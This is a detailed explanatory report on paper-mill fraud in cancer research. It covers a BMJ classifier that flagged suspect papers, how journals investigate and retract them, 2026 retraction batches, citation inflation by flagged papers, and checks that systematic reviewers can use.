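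The researchers could easily measure how serious the problem is by having a language model rewrite the retracted abstracts that the classifier now catches, then counting how many the classifier still flags. They don't report such a test in the paper. If most of the rewritten abstracts passed, the classifier would still be useful for finding old mill papers but unlikely to remain useful for screening new ones.

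Signals that don't depend on wording should stay useful for longer. A mill can easily reword a manuscript, but it still has to submit it from some account, list authors with some publication history and find reviewers. Clear Skies' tool, the Papermill Alarm, searches for connections between such details across many papers, which Notman compares to detecting bank fraud. Mills can adapt to this too, by using new email accounts or customers with clean records, but that takes more work than rewording a manuscript.

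Graf told Times Higher Education that publishers are also working with the makers of the machines that produce Western blots, to help verify results. If a machine could attach a reliable digital fingerprint to each image, an editor could ask for the original file and check where it came from. The fingerprint would be harder to fake than an abstract, but it would not cover older equipment or show whether someone had put the right sample in the machine.

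## Have flagged papers been investigated or retracted?

Journals retracted hundreds of papers in 2026, including some on cancer, but a general web search on the BMJ study found no retraction notice, expression of concern or institutional inquiry that cites the study or its list of flagged papers. The search did not check each of the year's notices, so it could have missed a few.

### Why isn't a flag enough?

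Under COPE's guidance, a journal should have clear evidence before it retracts a paper. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, that can be evidence that the findings are unreliable or fabricated, or evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism or compromised peer review. A journal can also retract a paper if it can't verify the authorship. Use of a paper mill is sufficient grounds for retraction, so an editor who could show that a mill produced a paper would not need to prove that the data were false.

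A flag does not prove that a paper is fake. If publishers retracted every paper on the list, they would probably withdraw tens of thousands of genuine papers along with the fakes.

According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. An editor therefore has to show that readers can't rely on the paper, but doesn't have to establish who faked it or which authors knew. A flag alone can't show that a paper is unreliable.

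An expression of concern requires less evidence than a retraction. COPE recommends one when an editor finds the concerns "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but lacks the information to decide on a correction or retraction. Whether a flag meets that standard probably depends on the journal. A flag is a fairly credible warning at Verduci's journal, where paper mills may have produced about three quarters of the cancer papers, but it means very little on an American epidemiology paper. The notice would also be attached to the authors' names until the inquiry ended, so it seems fairer to look for a specific problem first.

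A flag can still add to the case against a paper. When an editor suspects a whole group of papers, COPE advises weighing all the evidence, including circumstantial evidence. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* bases its recommended actions on whether the editor's confidence is low, medium or high. A flag alone would surely justify only low confidence, but a flag on a paper that also had a duplicated image and a late change of authors might justify more.

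### How does an investigation work?

Suppose a reader writes to a journal about a flagged gastric cancer paper from 2016, pointing out that one of its reagents can't target the gene under study. COPE's *What to do if you suspect fabricated data* is a flowchart for such cases, and COPE's *Fabricated data in a published article* (2023) keeps the same basic order:

1. The editor thanks the reader and explains how the journal will investigate.
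2. The editor considers asking another reviewer for a second opinion, then asks the authors for an explanation.
3. If the explanation is satisfactory, the editor apologises to the authors, corrects any honest error and tells the reader the outcome.
4. If it is unsatisfactory, the editor warns all the authors and then asks their institution to investigate. The editor also contacts the institution if the authors don't reply.
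5. The editor decides whether to correct the paper, retract it or leave it alone, and publishes a notice if one is needed.

Editors can check some complaints by reading the paper itself. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* describes how Steven Zielske, a scientist at Wayne State University, examined a 2018 article in the *American Journal of Cancer Research*. Two graphs for different cell lines were identical, and another graph and a table contained the same data for no apparent reason. Zielske posted the evidence on PubPeer in 2020 and contacted the editor. The journal retracted the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data".

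Other problems appear only in the raw data. Retraction Watch reported that John Loadsman, then editor-in-chief of *Anaesthesia and Intensive Care*, became suspicious of a clinical trial manuscript submitted to the journal in 2021. He asked for the data and found entire blocks repeated in the spreadsheet. His suspicions eventually led to inquiries into more than two dozen papers by a network of researchers.

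This check may be impossible for many flagged papers, which go back to 1999, because laboratories don't keep everything for that long. COPE's guidance allows an expression of concern, among other cases, when data that existed at publication have since disappeared. The notice can be permanent if the editor never resolves the doubt, and for some older flagged papers that may be the most an investigation can achieve.

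Journals may do better to investigate authorship. A journal can ask each listed author what they did and compare the answers with its submission records. If nobody can credibly explain who did the work, the editor has grounds to retract the paper without proving that any result was invented.

Asking the institution is probably the weakest step. A hospital that promotes doctors for publishing has a conflict of interest, and it may not know that a paper mill was involved. Under COPE's 2025 guidance, an editor who has good evidence should not delay a retraction because an institution's investigation is unfinished or the authors won't cooperate. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that he welcomed the change but wanted COPE to state more clearly that editors can usually act without the institution. He also called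 the advice on timing too vague, since a notice can take many months to appear after a journal decides to retract.

Editors may also face legal threats, either from people who oppose a retraction or from people who want one, and COPE wants publishers to have systems for helping editors respond. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* includes the case of a company that sued Elsevier for $1 billion in 2022 because the publisher had declined to retract a paper about the company's air-cleaning technology. A judge dismissed the case in October 2026.

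COPE's 2025 guidelines have a new section on batch retractions. Each notice should state that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, acknowledged that a batch can include authors who had no part in the fraud, and the guidance recommends that editors offer these authors a new review before publishing the notices. Any journal that started from the BMJ list would also need to offer this review.

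### The Hindawi precedent

Wiley's mass retraction of Hindawi papers is the closest precedent for retractions on the scale of the flags. More than 10,000 of the retractions came between late 2022 and early 2024, and GIJN later put the total above 11,300.

Wiley could act on so many papers because Hindawi had published many of them in special issues, which guest editors run. Hindawi suspended special issues for a time in 2023 because of manipulated peer review. Evidence that someone had manipulated an issue's peer review counted against many papers at once. The BMJ study's flags, however, connect papers only by their wording, across thousands of journals, so a publisher would first have to find out whether any of its flagged papers shared an editor, a reviewer or a submitting account.

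Wiley retracted about 5,500 Hindawi papers a year. At that pace, it would need around five years to deal with its 28,330 flagged cancer papers. It would probably take longer, since a fair inquiry would also have to clear the genuine papers.

Publishers retract papers at very different rates. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found a rate of 320 per 10,000 publications at Hindawi and about 4 per 10,000 at Elsevier. This eighty-fold difference partly reflects how hard each publisher has looked for problems, though Elsevier's papers may well be better on average. The classifier flagged around 1,000 of every 10,000 Elsevier cancer research papers.

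A single investigation can account for most of a publisher's retractions. At ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and conference papers, 98% of the 354 retractions came from one incident. A publisher with few retractions may not have had a large investigation yet.

### Do journals act on warnings?

Journals often don't act on flagged papers, even when the evidence is specific. Byrne's group and its collaborators had confirmed wrong reagent sequences in 712 genetics papers, but 97% of them remained uncorrected, according to GIJN, which means journals had acted on only about 20. The 97% figure dates from early 2025 at the latest, and I found no update for the same papers.

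A newer case has a retraction rate close to that of the genetics papers. Fabian Wittmers, a postdoctoral researcher at Oregon State University, began sending batches of suspect papers to Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* in April 2025. By August 2026 he had reported 352, of which the journal had retracted 12, or about 3%, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* (2026). Some of his reports may have been recent, and the journal may have good reasons to keep some of the papers.

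Journals can also take years to act on warnings about research ethics. By July 2026, they had retracted only dozens of the 400 transplant studies flagged in 2019 over concerns about how the organs were obtained, according to Retraction Watch.

The journal *Ceramics International*, also published by Elsevier, did much better. The sleuth Mu Yang reported 80 of its papers to the publisher on 23 April 2025. Retractions began in July 2026 and had reached 56 by 20 August, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026). Even if all 56 were on Yang's list, the first retractions came almost 15 months after the report. An outside expert acting as an independent ethics adviser requested more than 50 of the retractions, which may have helped, since the adviser had no history with the papers.

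Workload accounts for part of the delay. Sabina Alam's ethics team at Taylor & Francis handled 175 cases in 2019, none of them about paper mills. In 2023 it had almost 4,000, and half were about paper mills. The cases include both new submissions and published papers, so the same staff may have to choose between blocking fake submissions and removing fake papers already published.

Money is also a factor, because a journal earns nothing by retracting a paper. Byrne told GIJN that the choice was to pay publishers for corrections or to "forget the publishers and do it ourselves". Paying them would fund the investigators, but it would also reward publishers for papers they should have rejected.

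### What did journals retract in 2026?

Retractions over paper mills were already increasing before the BMJ study appeared. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an analysis on the publisher MDPI's blog, found more of them in 2025 than in earlier years. It also warned that one large batch can distort a year's figures. More retractions in 2026 would therefore not show that the study had an effect.

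The table covers the 2026 retractions that most clearly involve cancer research or suspected paper mills. It is not a complete count.

| Journal | Retractions in 2026 | Main concerns | Inquiry began | Cancer papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bioengineered* | 119 in October | Suspected paper-mill activity and other integrity problems | 2021 | Unclear |
| *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy* | 136 | Images, authorship changes and citations | Unclear | At least 3 |
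| *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* | 120 from June to August | Manipulated peer review | 2025 | Some |
| *Frontiers in Oncology* | At least 4 in August | Unclear | Unclear | Probably all |
| A Springer Nature journal | 1, reported in November | Errors | Unclear | 1 |

**Bioengineered**, a Taylor & Francis journal, has the clearest connection to paper mills and evidence that the BMJ study did not prompt its inquiry. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) traces the concerns to 2021, when the journal began investigating a surge in submissions and in requests to change the authors afterwards. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist and sleuth at Radboud University, later led an analysis of the journal. In 2025 the publisher put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 articles and stopped accepting submissions to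 concentrate on the inquiry.

The notices at least warned readers in the meantime. Even if all 119 papers retracted in October came from that group, they made up at most about 12% of it. The journal covers biotechnology generally, so the number of retractions can't be used as a count of cancer papers.

**Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy.** Retraction Watch reported that, of the 136 notices that followed Elsevier's review, 71 cited problems with images and 48 with references. Several described irregularities that could indicate systematic manipulation, though it is unclear whether the papers are connected.

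At least three of the journal's 2026 notices concern cancer:

- *Retraction notice to "Current status and future therapeutic perspectives of glioblastoma multiforme"* (2026) withdrew a 2017 article on a brain cancer;
- *Retraction notice to "Multiple strategies with the synergistic approach"* (2026) withdrew a 2021 article on colorectal cancer;
- *Retraction notice to "Recent advances in glioblastoma multiforme therapy"* (2026) withdrew a 2022 article on brain cancer treatment.

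The 2017 article was a literature review, and the titles of the other two suggest that they were too. The BMJ study excluded reviews, so if PubMed lists all three as reviews, the classifier didn't screen or flag them. The notice for the 2017 article appeared online on 26 February 2026, only four weeks after *The BMJ* published the study. No evidence suggests that the September 2025 preprint encouraged Elsevier's review, but nobody outside the company can rule that out without knowing when the review began.

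Elsevier told Retraction Watch that in 2025 it learned of possible manipulation in special issues of the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, along with plagiarism, duplicated images and authorship problems. It then widened its inquiry to more recent issues. Nearly all of the 120 retracted papers had authors in China, and the subjects included cancer cell mutations, sleep apnoea and pain.

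The BMJ study is unlikely to have prompted these notices either. They refer to manipulated peer review, which a classifier that reads abstracts can't detect, and many of the papers date from 2025, after the period the study screened. Even the list Wittmers had sent directly to the journal included only one of the 120 papers the publisher identified from its own records.

The retraction notices used almost exactly the wording that COPE recommends for batches of papers. Readers can learn from it that the problem was widespread, but not what was wrong with any one paper. One researcher who had three papers retracted told Retraction Watch that he was asking the journal for the specific details and the official reason.

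**Frontiers in Oncology** accepted at least four retraction notices on 7 August 2026, all in its section on molecular and cellular oncology. One was for a paper about how gastric cancer cells pass on the ability to spread to lymph nodes. Gastric cancer has the highest flag rate of any cancer type, so the classifier may well have flagged this paper, but there is no public way to check. The notices could have come from a single inquiry or from an editor clearing several unrelated cases on the same day.

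In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* quoted Byrne on SMMC-7721, the main cell line in the retracted liver cancer paper. Researchers have used the line as a model of liver cancer, but Byrne explained that it is actually a cervical cancer line, contaminated with the fast-growing HeLa cells that have taken over many other laboratory cultures. The cell line alone does not explain the retraction.

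Byrne is one of the BMJ study's authors, but she was commenting on a paper that the journal had already retracted, and nothing indicates that she or the classifier prompted the decision. Scancar and colleagues do mention the broader problem of misidentified cell lines, reporting that liver cancer lines make up 15% of all known cases and gastric cancer lines make up 25%. A journal could search its archive for the names of misidentified lines without the classifier, and each match would give an editor a specific question for the authors.

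### What else could explain the retractions?

Some of the year's largest batches of retractions had nothing to do with cancer. *Science of the Total Environment*, another Elsevier journal, had retracted 165 papers by September, most of them for suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Together with the ceramics, biology and pharmacology journals, it retracted at least 477 papers in 2026, nearly half of them from the environmental and ceramics journals. The pattern looks much more like a publisher cleaning up several troubled journals than a response to a study of cancer papers.

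Citation indexes are a more likely influence. Clarivate put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and dropped it from Web of Science in May 2025. It dropped *Science of the Total Environment* that November. Clarivate also put *Heliyon* on hold in September 2024, and the journal retracted more than 650 papers after an internal audit. Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026, which meant the journal would get an impact factor again.

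*Heliyon* had a strong reason to clean up, because a journal that loses its index listing loses authors. Journals have so far lost nothing by ignoring flagged papers. Index decisions can't explain everything, though. The inquiry at *Bioengineered* began about three years before Clarivate's hold, and the same doubts may have prompted both the index and the publisher to act.

The US National Library of Medicine is also reviewing *Scientific Reports*, a very large journal. In October 2026, the journal's chief editor wrote that the library had paused indexing its new papers during the review. The editor mentioned the journal's rapid growth but did not give the library's reason. No public information connects the review with the BMJ study.

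### Could anyone tell if the study had prompted a retraction?

Linking a retraction to the classifier would be difficult, because Barnett shares the list of flagged papers only on request. An outsider can't check whether a retracted paper was on it, and there is no public record of which journals have asked for it. A journal could request its flagged papers, find duplicated images in ten of them and retract them for that reason. The retraction notices would be accurate without mentioning the classifier. COPE's guidance allows a notice to credit the person who raised the concern, but only "if relevant, and with permission".

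The ceramics case was easier to follow because the evidence was public. Of the 56 retraction notices, 43 referred to PubPeer comments, so readers can compare the dates and see what the journal acted on.

Even with the full list, finding a retracted paper on it would not prove that the list led to the retraction. The classifier caught 87% of known mill papers in its tests, so if a journal found 100 mill papers by its own methods, roughly 87 would be on the list even if nobody there knew of the study. An inquiry would be better evidence if it began after September 2025, at a journal that had requested the list, and investigated the flagged papers first.

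Barnett's team could supply some of this information without exposing any author. It could publish how many journals and institutions have asked for the list, and ask them what they did with it. It could also report how many papers from each of the 2026 batches the classifier had flagged.

It may also be too early to expect results. The ceramics journal took almost 15 months to go from a list of specific complaints to its first retractions. At that pace, a journal that opened an inquiry on the day the BMJ study came out would not retract anything until spring 2027. So the lack of a notice citing the study is only weak evidence that nobody has acted on it.

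### Why so few retractions say little about the flags

The five journals in the table retracted about 380 papers, or roughly one for every 690 flagged papers. There are almost four times as many flagged cancer papers as retractions in the Retraction Watch Database, which contains just over 68,000 from all fields and years.

One in 690 is not the share of flags that have proved correct, because many of the 380 papers are not about cancer, and others were reviews or appeared too late for the study to screen. The 261,245 flags also include most of the roughly 2,200 retracted papers that the researchers used to train and test the classifier. The table omits cancer papers that other journals retracted in 2026.

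A complete count of retractions would still depend far more on how often journals act than on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose journals eventually retract 3% of the mill papers on the list, similar to the rate at which they dealt with the faulty genetics papers. There would be about 4,600 retractions using the lower estimate of how many flags are correct, and 7,200 using the higher one. At 30%, there would be 46,000 to 72,000.

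The genetics papers show that a low number can be misleading, because the journals' response to them wrongly suggested that nearly all of them were fine.

A journal's decision to clear a paper can be wrong as well. Springer Nature investigated possible duplication between two papers on education and cleared their author, who denies wrongdoing. More than a year later, the Norwegian body that rates journals concluded that there was "no doubt" of duplication. A retraction doesn't prove misconduct either, because journals also retract papers for honest mistakes, and a batch retraction can include authors who did nothing wrong.

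Barnett's team could learn more by taking the papers that no journal had retracted by June 2025, matching each flagged paper with an unflagged one from the same journal, year and subject, and following both for several years. If journals then retracted the flagged papers much more often, particularly for faked data or sold authorship, the flags would have predicted outcomes the researchers didn't know when they made them. The team would have to leave out journals that had requested the list, since they would be looking harder at the flagged papers.

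## How are suspected papers used while they remain in the literature?

Most flagged papers have no notice, so researchers can cite them like any other work. The retracted liver cancer study that relied on a mislabelled cell line had nearly 200 citations, according to Retraction Watch. Nobody has shown that it came from a paper mill, but mill papers also accumulate citations, possibly faster than genuine ones.

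### Do flagged papers attract more citations?

In May 2026 Barnett and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv that followed up the BMJ study, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published it by mid-October. They ran the classifier on 33,159 papers that 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals published from 2012 to 2023. It flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%. Xu reports that *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers. Barnett said the results contradicted the idea that paper mills publish only in low-impact journals.

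The team then found that flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as unflagged ones, with the widest gap in the first years after publication. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), which covers the journal version, reports 50% to 100% more citations within one to three years. The flagged papers also had fewer readers and online visits.

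Rediff overstates the finding by describing 4,000 papers "with fake citation patterns". The pattern is a difference between two groups, so any one flagged paper may have an ordinary citation record. QUT's October release, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop*, uses the more cautious phrase "likely manipulation".

Some of the 4,085 flagged papers are probably genuine, perhaps 250 to 1,300 based on the error rates in the classifier's two main tests. If those errors were random, they would make the citation gap look smaller than it is. For example, if a quarter of the flagged papers were genuine and cited at the normal rate, the mill papers would need about 2.3 times the normal number of citations for the whole group to average double. But if the classifier wrongly flagged mainly papers on popular subjects, those errors could create some of the gap.

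### Are paper mills selling citations?

Barnett told Xu that a dishonest researcher who buys from a paper mill gets high citations along with the published paper. His team's main evidence for this is that flagged papers mostly cite, and are cited by, other flagged papers. Flagged papers make up 12% of the sample, so if the papers in it cited each other at random, only about 12% of those citations would come from flagged ones.

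The popularity of a research subject could produce a similar pattern. Many of the retracted mill papers concern microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, which were popular in cancer biology for much of this period. Papers on a popular subject attract citations quickly, cite one another heavily and lose attention when the field moves on.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose papers on these RNAs get 20 citations each and all other papers get eight, whether or not the classifier flags them. If RNA papers make up 80% of the flagged group and 20% of the rest, flagged papers will average 17.6 citations and unflagged ones 10.4. Flagged papers would then have almost 70% more citations on average, even if nobody had bought any.

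The choice of journal could have a similar effect. Rediff reports that suspect papers clustered in a few journals, including *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*. If papers in those journals usually get more citations than papers in the other 18, a flagged paper could look over-cited in the full sample but be typical of its own journal. Comparing papers of the same age accounts for the extra time older papers have had to collect citations, but not for differences in journal or subject. Xu mentions no adjustment for either, and the case for manipulation depends heavily on whether the citation gap would remain after such an adjustment.

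The classifier is less likely to have simply learned to flag highly cited work. Many of its control papers were highly cited or came from prestigious journals, so if it learned anything related to popularity, it probably linked that to genuine papers. It could still flag papers on certain heavily cited subjects more often, because a paper's wording depends on its subject.

The low readership is the best evidence that fashion doesn't fully explain the citations. A popular subject should bring readers as well as citations, whereas a paper mill can add a reference to a manuscript without anyone opening the cited paper. But the low readership could have innocent explanations. Authors may cite a routine gene study after reading only its abstract on PubMed, which might not count as a visit to the journal's website. Whatever tool counted the readers may also have poor coverage in China, where many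 of the flagged papers come from.

Mills could also inflate citations without selling them, as a by-product of reusing text. A mill that reuses an old introduction probably reuses its references too, so each new manuscript would cite earlier ones from the same template. This would raise citation counts just as much as selling citations would. According to Xu, the researchers think that mills cite their own previous work.

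The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network on preprint servers that used language models to rephrase legitimate research in order to inflate citation counts. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, came across it while checking who had recently cited her work. This network makes Barnett's explanation more believable, though it is not evidence about cancer journals.

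Some manipulation seems likely, but it is still unclear how much of the citation gap it explains. A better test would match each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same type of RNA, from the same journal and year. If the flagged papers still had more citations, and almost all the extra citations came from other flagged papers, the topic's popularity would be a poor explanation.

### What do extra citations do for a journal?

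They raise its impact factor. To calculate a journal's impact factor for 2020, Clarivate counts the citations made that year to the papers the journal published in 2018 and 2019, then divides by the number of those papers. Here is a hypothetical journal in which 12% of papers are flagged and each flagged paper gets twice the usual number of citations:

| Papers from 2018 and 2019 | Number | Citations each in 2020 | Total citations |
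|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 176 | 10 | 1,760 |
| Flagged | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| All | 200 | 11.2 | 2,240 |

If the 24 flagged papers had the same citation rate as the others, the journal's impact factor would be 10. Their extra citations raise it by 12%, to 11.2. This citation advantage is largest in the papers' first years, when citations count towards the impact factor.

Barnett's team estimated that mill papers may have raised a similar measure, which they called the two-year citation rate, by 10% to 21% a year at the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*. These figures are plausible given the example above, but the estimate depends on the extra citations coming from mills rather than from fashionable topics.

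Xu also reports that flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations at this journal and at *Molecular Cancer*. This figure probably covers a narrower set than all the citations the journals received, such as citations to their flagged papers. If it covered all of them, removing the citations from flagged papers would cut a journal's citation rate by more than half, whereas reversing an inflation of 10% to 21% would cut it by only about 9% to 17%.

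In many countries, researchers applying for jobs and grants are judged partly on whether they publish in high-impact journals. A higher impact factor therefore attracts more submissions to a journal and, if the journal charges authors, brings in more fees. Mills also benefit if they charge more for places in high-impact journals, because each paper that raises a journal's impact factor makes the next place there easier to sell.

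All of this can happen without an editor knowing about the scheme. But an editor who investigates popular papers risks losing citations for their own journal while rival journals keep theirs.

BMC, part of Springer Nature, publishes both journals. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, said in July that she was organising a review of the findings and would act where appropriate. While the review was under way, she would not comment on whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors. This is more than Springer Nature appears to have said publicly about the BMJ study. The reviewers could start with the *Molecular Cancer* papers in which Byrne's group had already found wrong reagent sequences, and should probably first check any that the classifier also flagged.

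### Do suspect papers reach guidelines and patents?

Some suspected papers are still used, but the clearest recent figures concern a different suspected mill, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes it as an authorship-for-sale scheme, not a real network of scientists. Papers listing the network as an author's affiliation began to appear in 2019, often with co-authors in several countries. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study, reports that the network's members cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder. Retractions and institutional action have dealt with only part of its output.

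McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 of the network's papers. Policy documents cited 57 of them (about 3%), clinical guidelines cited 12 (0.6%) and patents cited 480 (24%).

A guideline or patent can cite a paper without depending on it. A guideline panel may cite a study only to dismiss it, and patents often cite earlier work as background. A paper with a sold authorship slot has a false author list, but its data may still be genuine. The 12 papers cited in guidelines still deserve a check, because a guideline can affect the treatment of many patients and checking 12 papers is not much work.

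McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy and clinical guidance. Readers would need the citation rates for ordinary papers of the same age and subject to judge that claim. If guidelines cited 2% of those papers, for example, but only 0.6% of the network's, that would suggest that panels were already avoiding many of the network's papers.

These percentages can't be applied to the flagged cancer papers. McIntosh chose papers by an author's affiliation, not by their wording. The flags are also concentrated in laboratory research, and the BMJ study left out clinical trials, which treatment guidelines depend on most. Flagged papers are therefore less likely to influence a guideline directly, though they could still encourage researchers to pursue a useless drug target.

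The network's exposure in August 2022 does not seem to have ended many careers. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% continued to publish afterwards and 23% were linked to a grant. Nearly a quarter of the papers were also linked to at least one grant. McIntosh wants funders to look at applicants' co-authors and networks as well as their citation counts. This makes sense, particularly if mills can inflate those counts.

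### What can authors of systematic reviews do?

A systematic review uses a fixed method to gather the studies on a question, and often combines their results in a meta-analysis. Journals have retracted so few of the suspect papers that excluding retracted ones is not enough to protect a review.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the 2025 VITALITY study, which traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials into 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials changed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of these meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews went into 157 guideline documents. The trials came from all of medicine, and many had nothing to do with paper mills.

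#### Checking whether a study is trustworthy

INSPECT-SR is a set of 21 checks for signs that a randomised trial may be fabricated or contain critical errors. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, backed its development and recommends using it before reviewers extract any data, so that they don't waste time on a trial they will later exclude.

The best evidence for this kind of check comes from a related tool. The authors of a Cochrane review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted for COVID-19, wrote their own assessment with six parts. They checked for:

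- retractions;
- registration before the trial began;
- ethics approval;
- a plausible group of authors;
- adequate reporting;
- plausible results.

In the review's first update, the review team excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which substantially changed the results and conclusions. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* presents this as showing how fraudulent trials distort a meta-analysis. The change is good evidence that the checks can matter, but it does not show that every excluded trial was fraudulent. An honest team could fail the checks because it registered its trial late, and a careful fabricator could pass them by registering a trial and inventing plausible numbers.

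INSPECT-SR covers only trials, so reviewers of laboratory research need other checks. They can verify reagent sequences, search for misidentified cell lines, look for duplicated images and read any comments on PubPeer. Byrne's group has found hundreds of published papers with incorrect reagent sequences or misidentified cell lines, which supports the first two checks. Reviewers can decide whether to rely on a result without knowing whether a paper mill produced it.

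The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) suggests warning signs for another kind of suspect paper, the formulaic analysis of a public health database. The signs include template-like titles, implausibly large effects, no registration in advance and no correction for testing many associations at once. The advice responds to an analysis, co-authored by Byrne, which estimated that about 11,577 more papers used nine popular datasets in 2025 than earlier trends predicted. This increase is a reason to be alert, but it doesn't show how well the warning signs separate bad papers from good ones. Some of the signs are also less useful for laboratory cancer research, where researchers rarely register experiments in advance.

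#### Running the analysis with and without suspect studies

Reviewers who can't decide whether a study is genuine can calculate the result with and without it, which is called a sensitivity analysis. For example, a review might include eight equally large studies of a possible cancer drug in mice. Five report that it shrinks tumours by 10% on average, and three suspect ones report 50%. The average is 25% with all eight studies and 10% without the suspect three, so more than half of the apparent benefit depends on the suspect studies. If both averages had been close to 10%, it would hardly have mattered whether those studies were genuine.

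The VITALITY results support this approach, because comparing meta-analyses with and without retracted trials showed which conclusions depended on them. But the researchers could use retraction notices to identify which trials to remove. Reviewers dealing with unretracted papers have to decide for themselves, and should set the rule for excluding papers before they see the results. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, label studies as suspect because they disagree with them.

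A review team could ask Barnett which of its included studies the classifier flagged and use that information in a sensitivity analysis, but it should not permanently exclude papers because they were flagged.

#### Asking the authors

Reviewers can also ask a study's authors for the original data, the ethics approval or an explanation of an odd result. The best evidence for doing so is indirect. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of them. Many of these problems would probably have been hard to see in a summary table. However, these manuscripts were all sent to one journal, so the figure is weak evidence of how common false data are in published cancer research.

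Systematic reviewers can ask for a study's data but, unlike journal editors, can't refuse to publish the study until they get it. Authors may ignore the request because they have changed jobs, have lost the files or lack permission to share patient records, so a failure to reply is weak evidence of fraud. Reviewers can treat such a study as unresolved and include it in the sensitivity analysis. If the data do arrive, someone on the review team has to know how to check them.

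All three safeguards take time that many review teams don't have. A sensible order is to check retraction notices and PubPeer first, apply the longer checks to studies that raise concerns, and write to authors only when their answer could change the review's result.

Reviewers should also search for retractions again just before publication and at each update, because a study may be retracted after they include it. Only 5% of systematic reviews that included a retracted study were later corrected.
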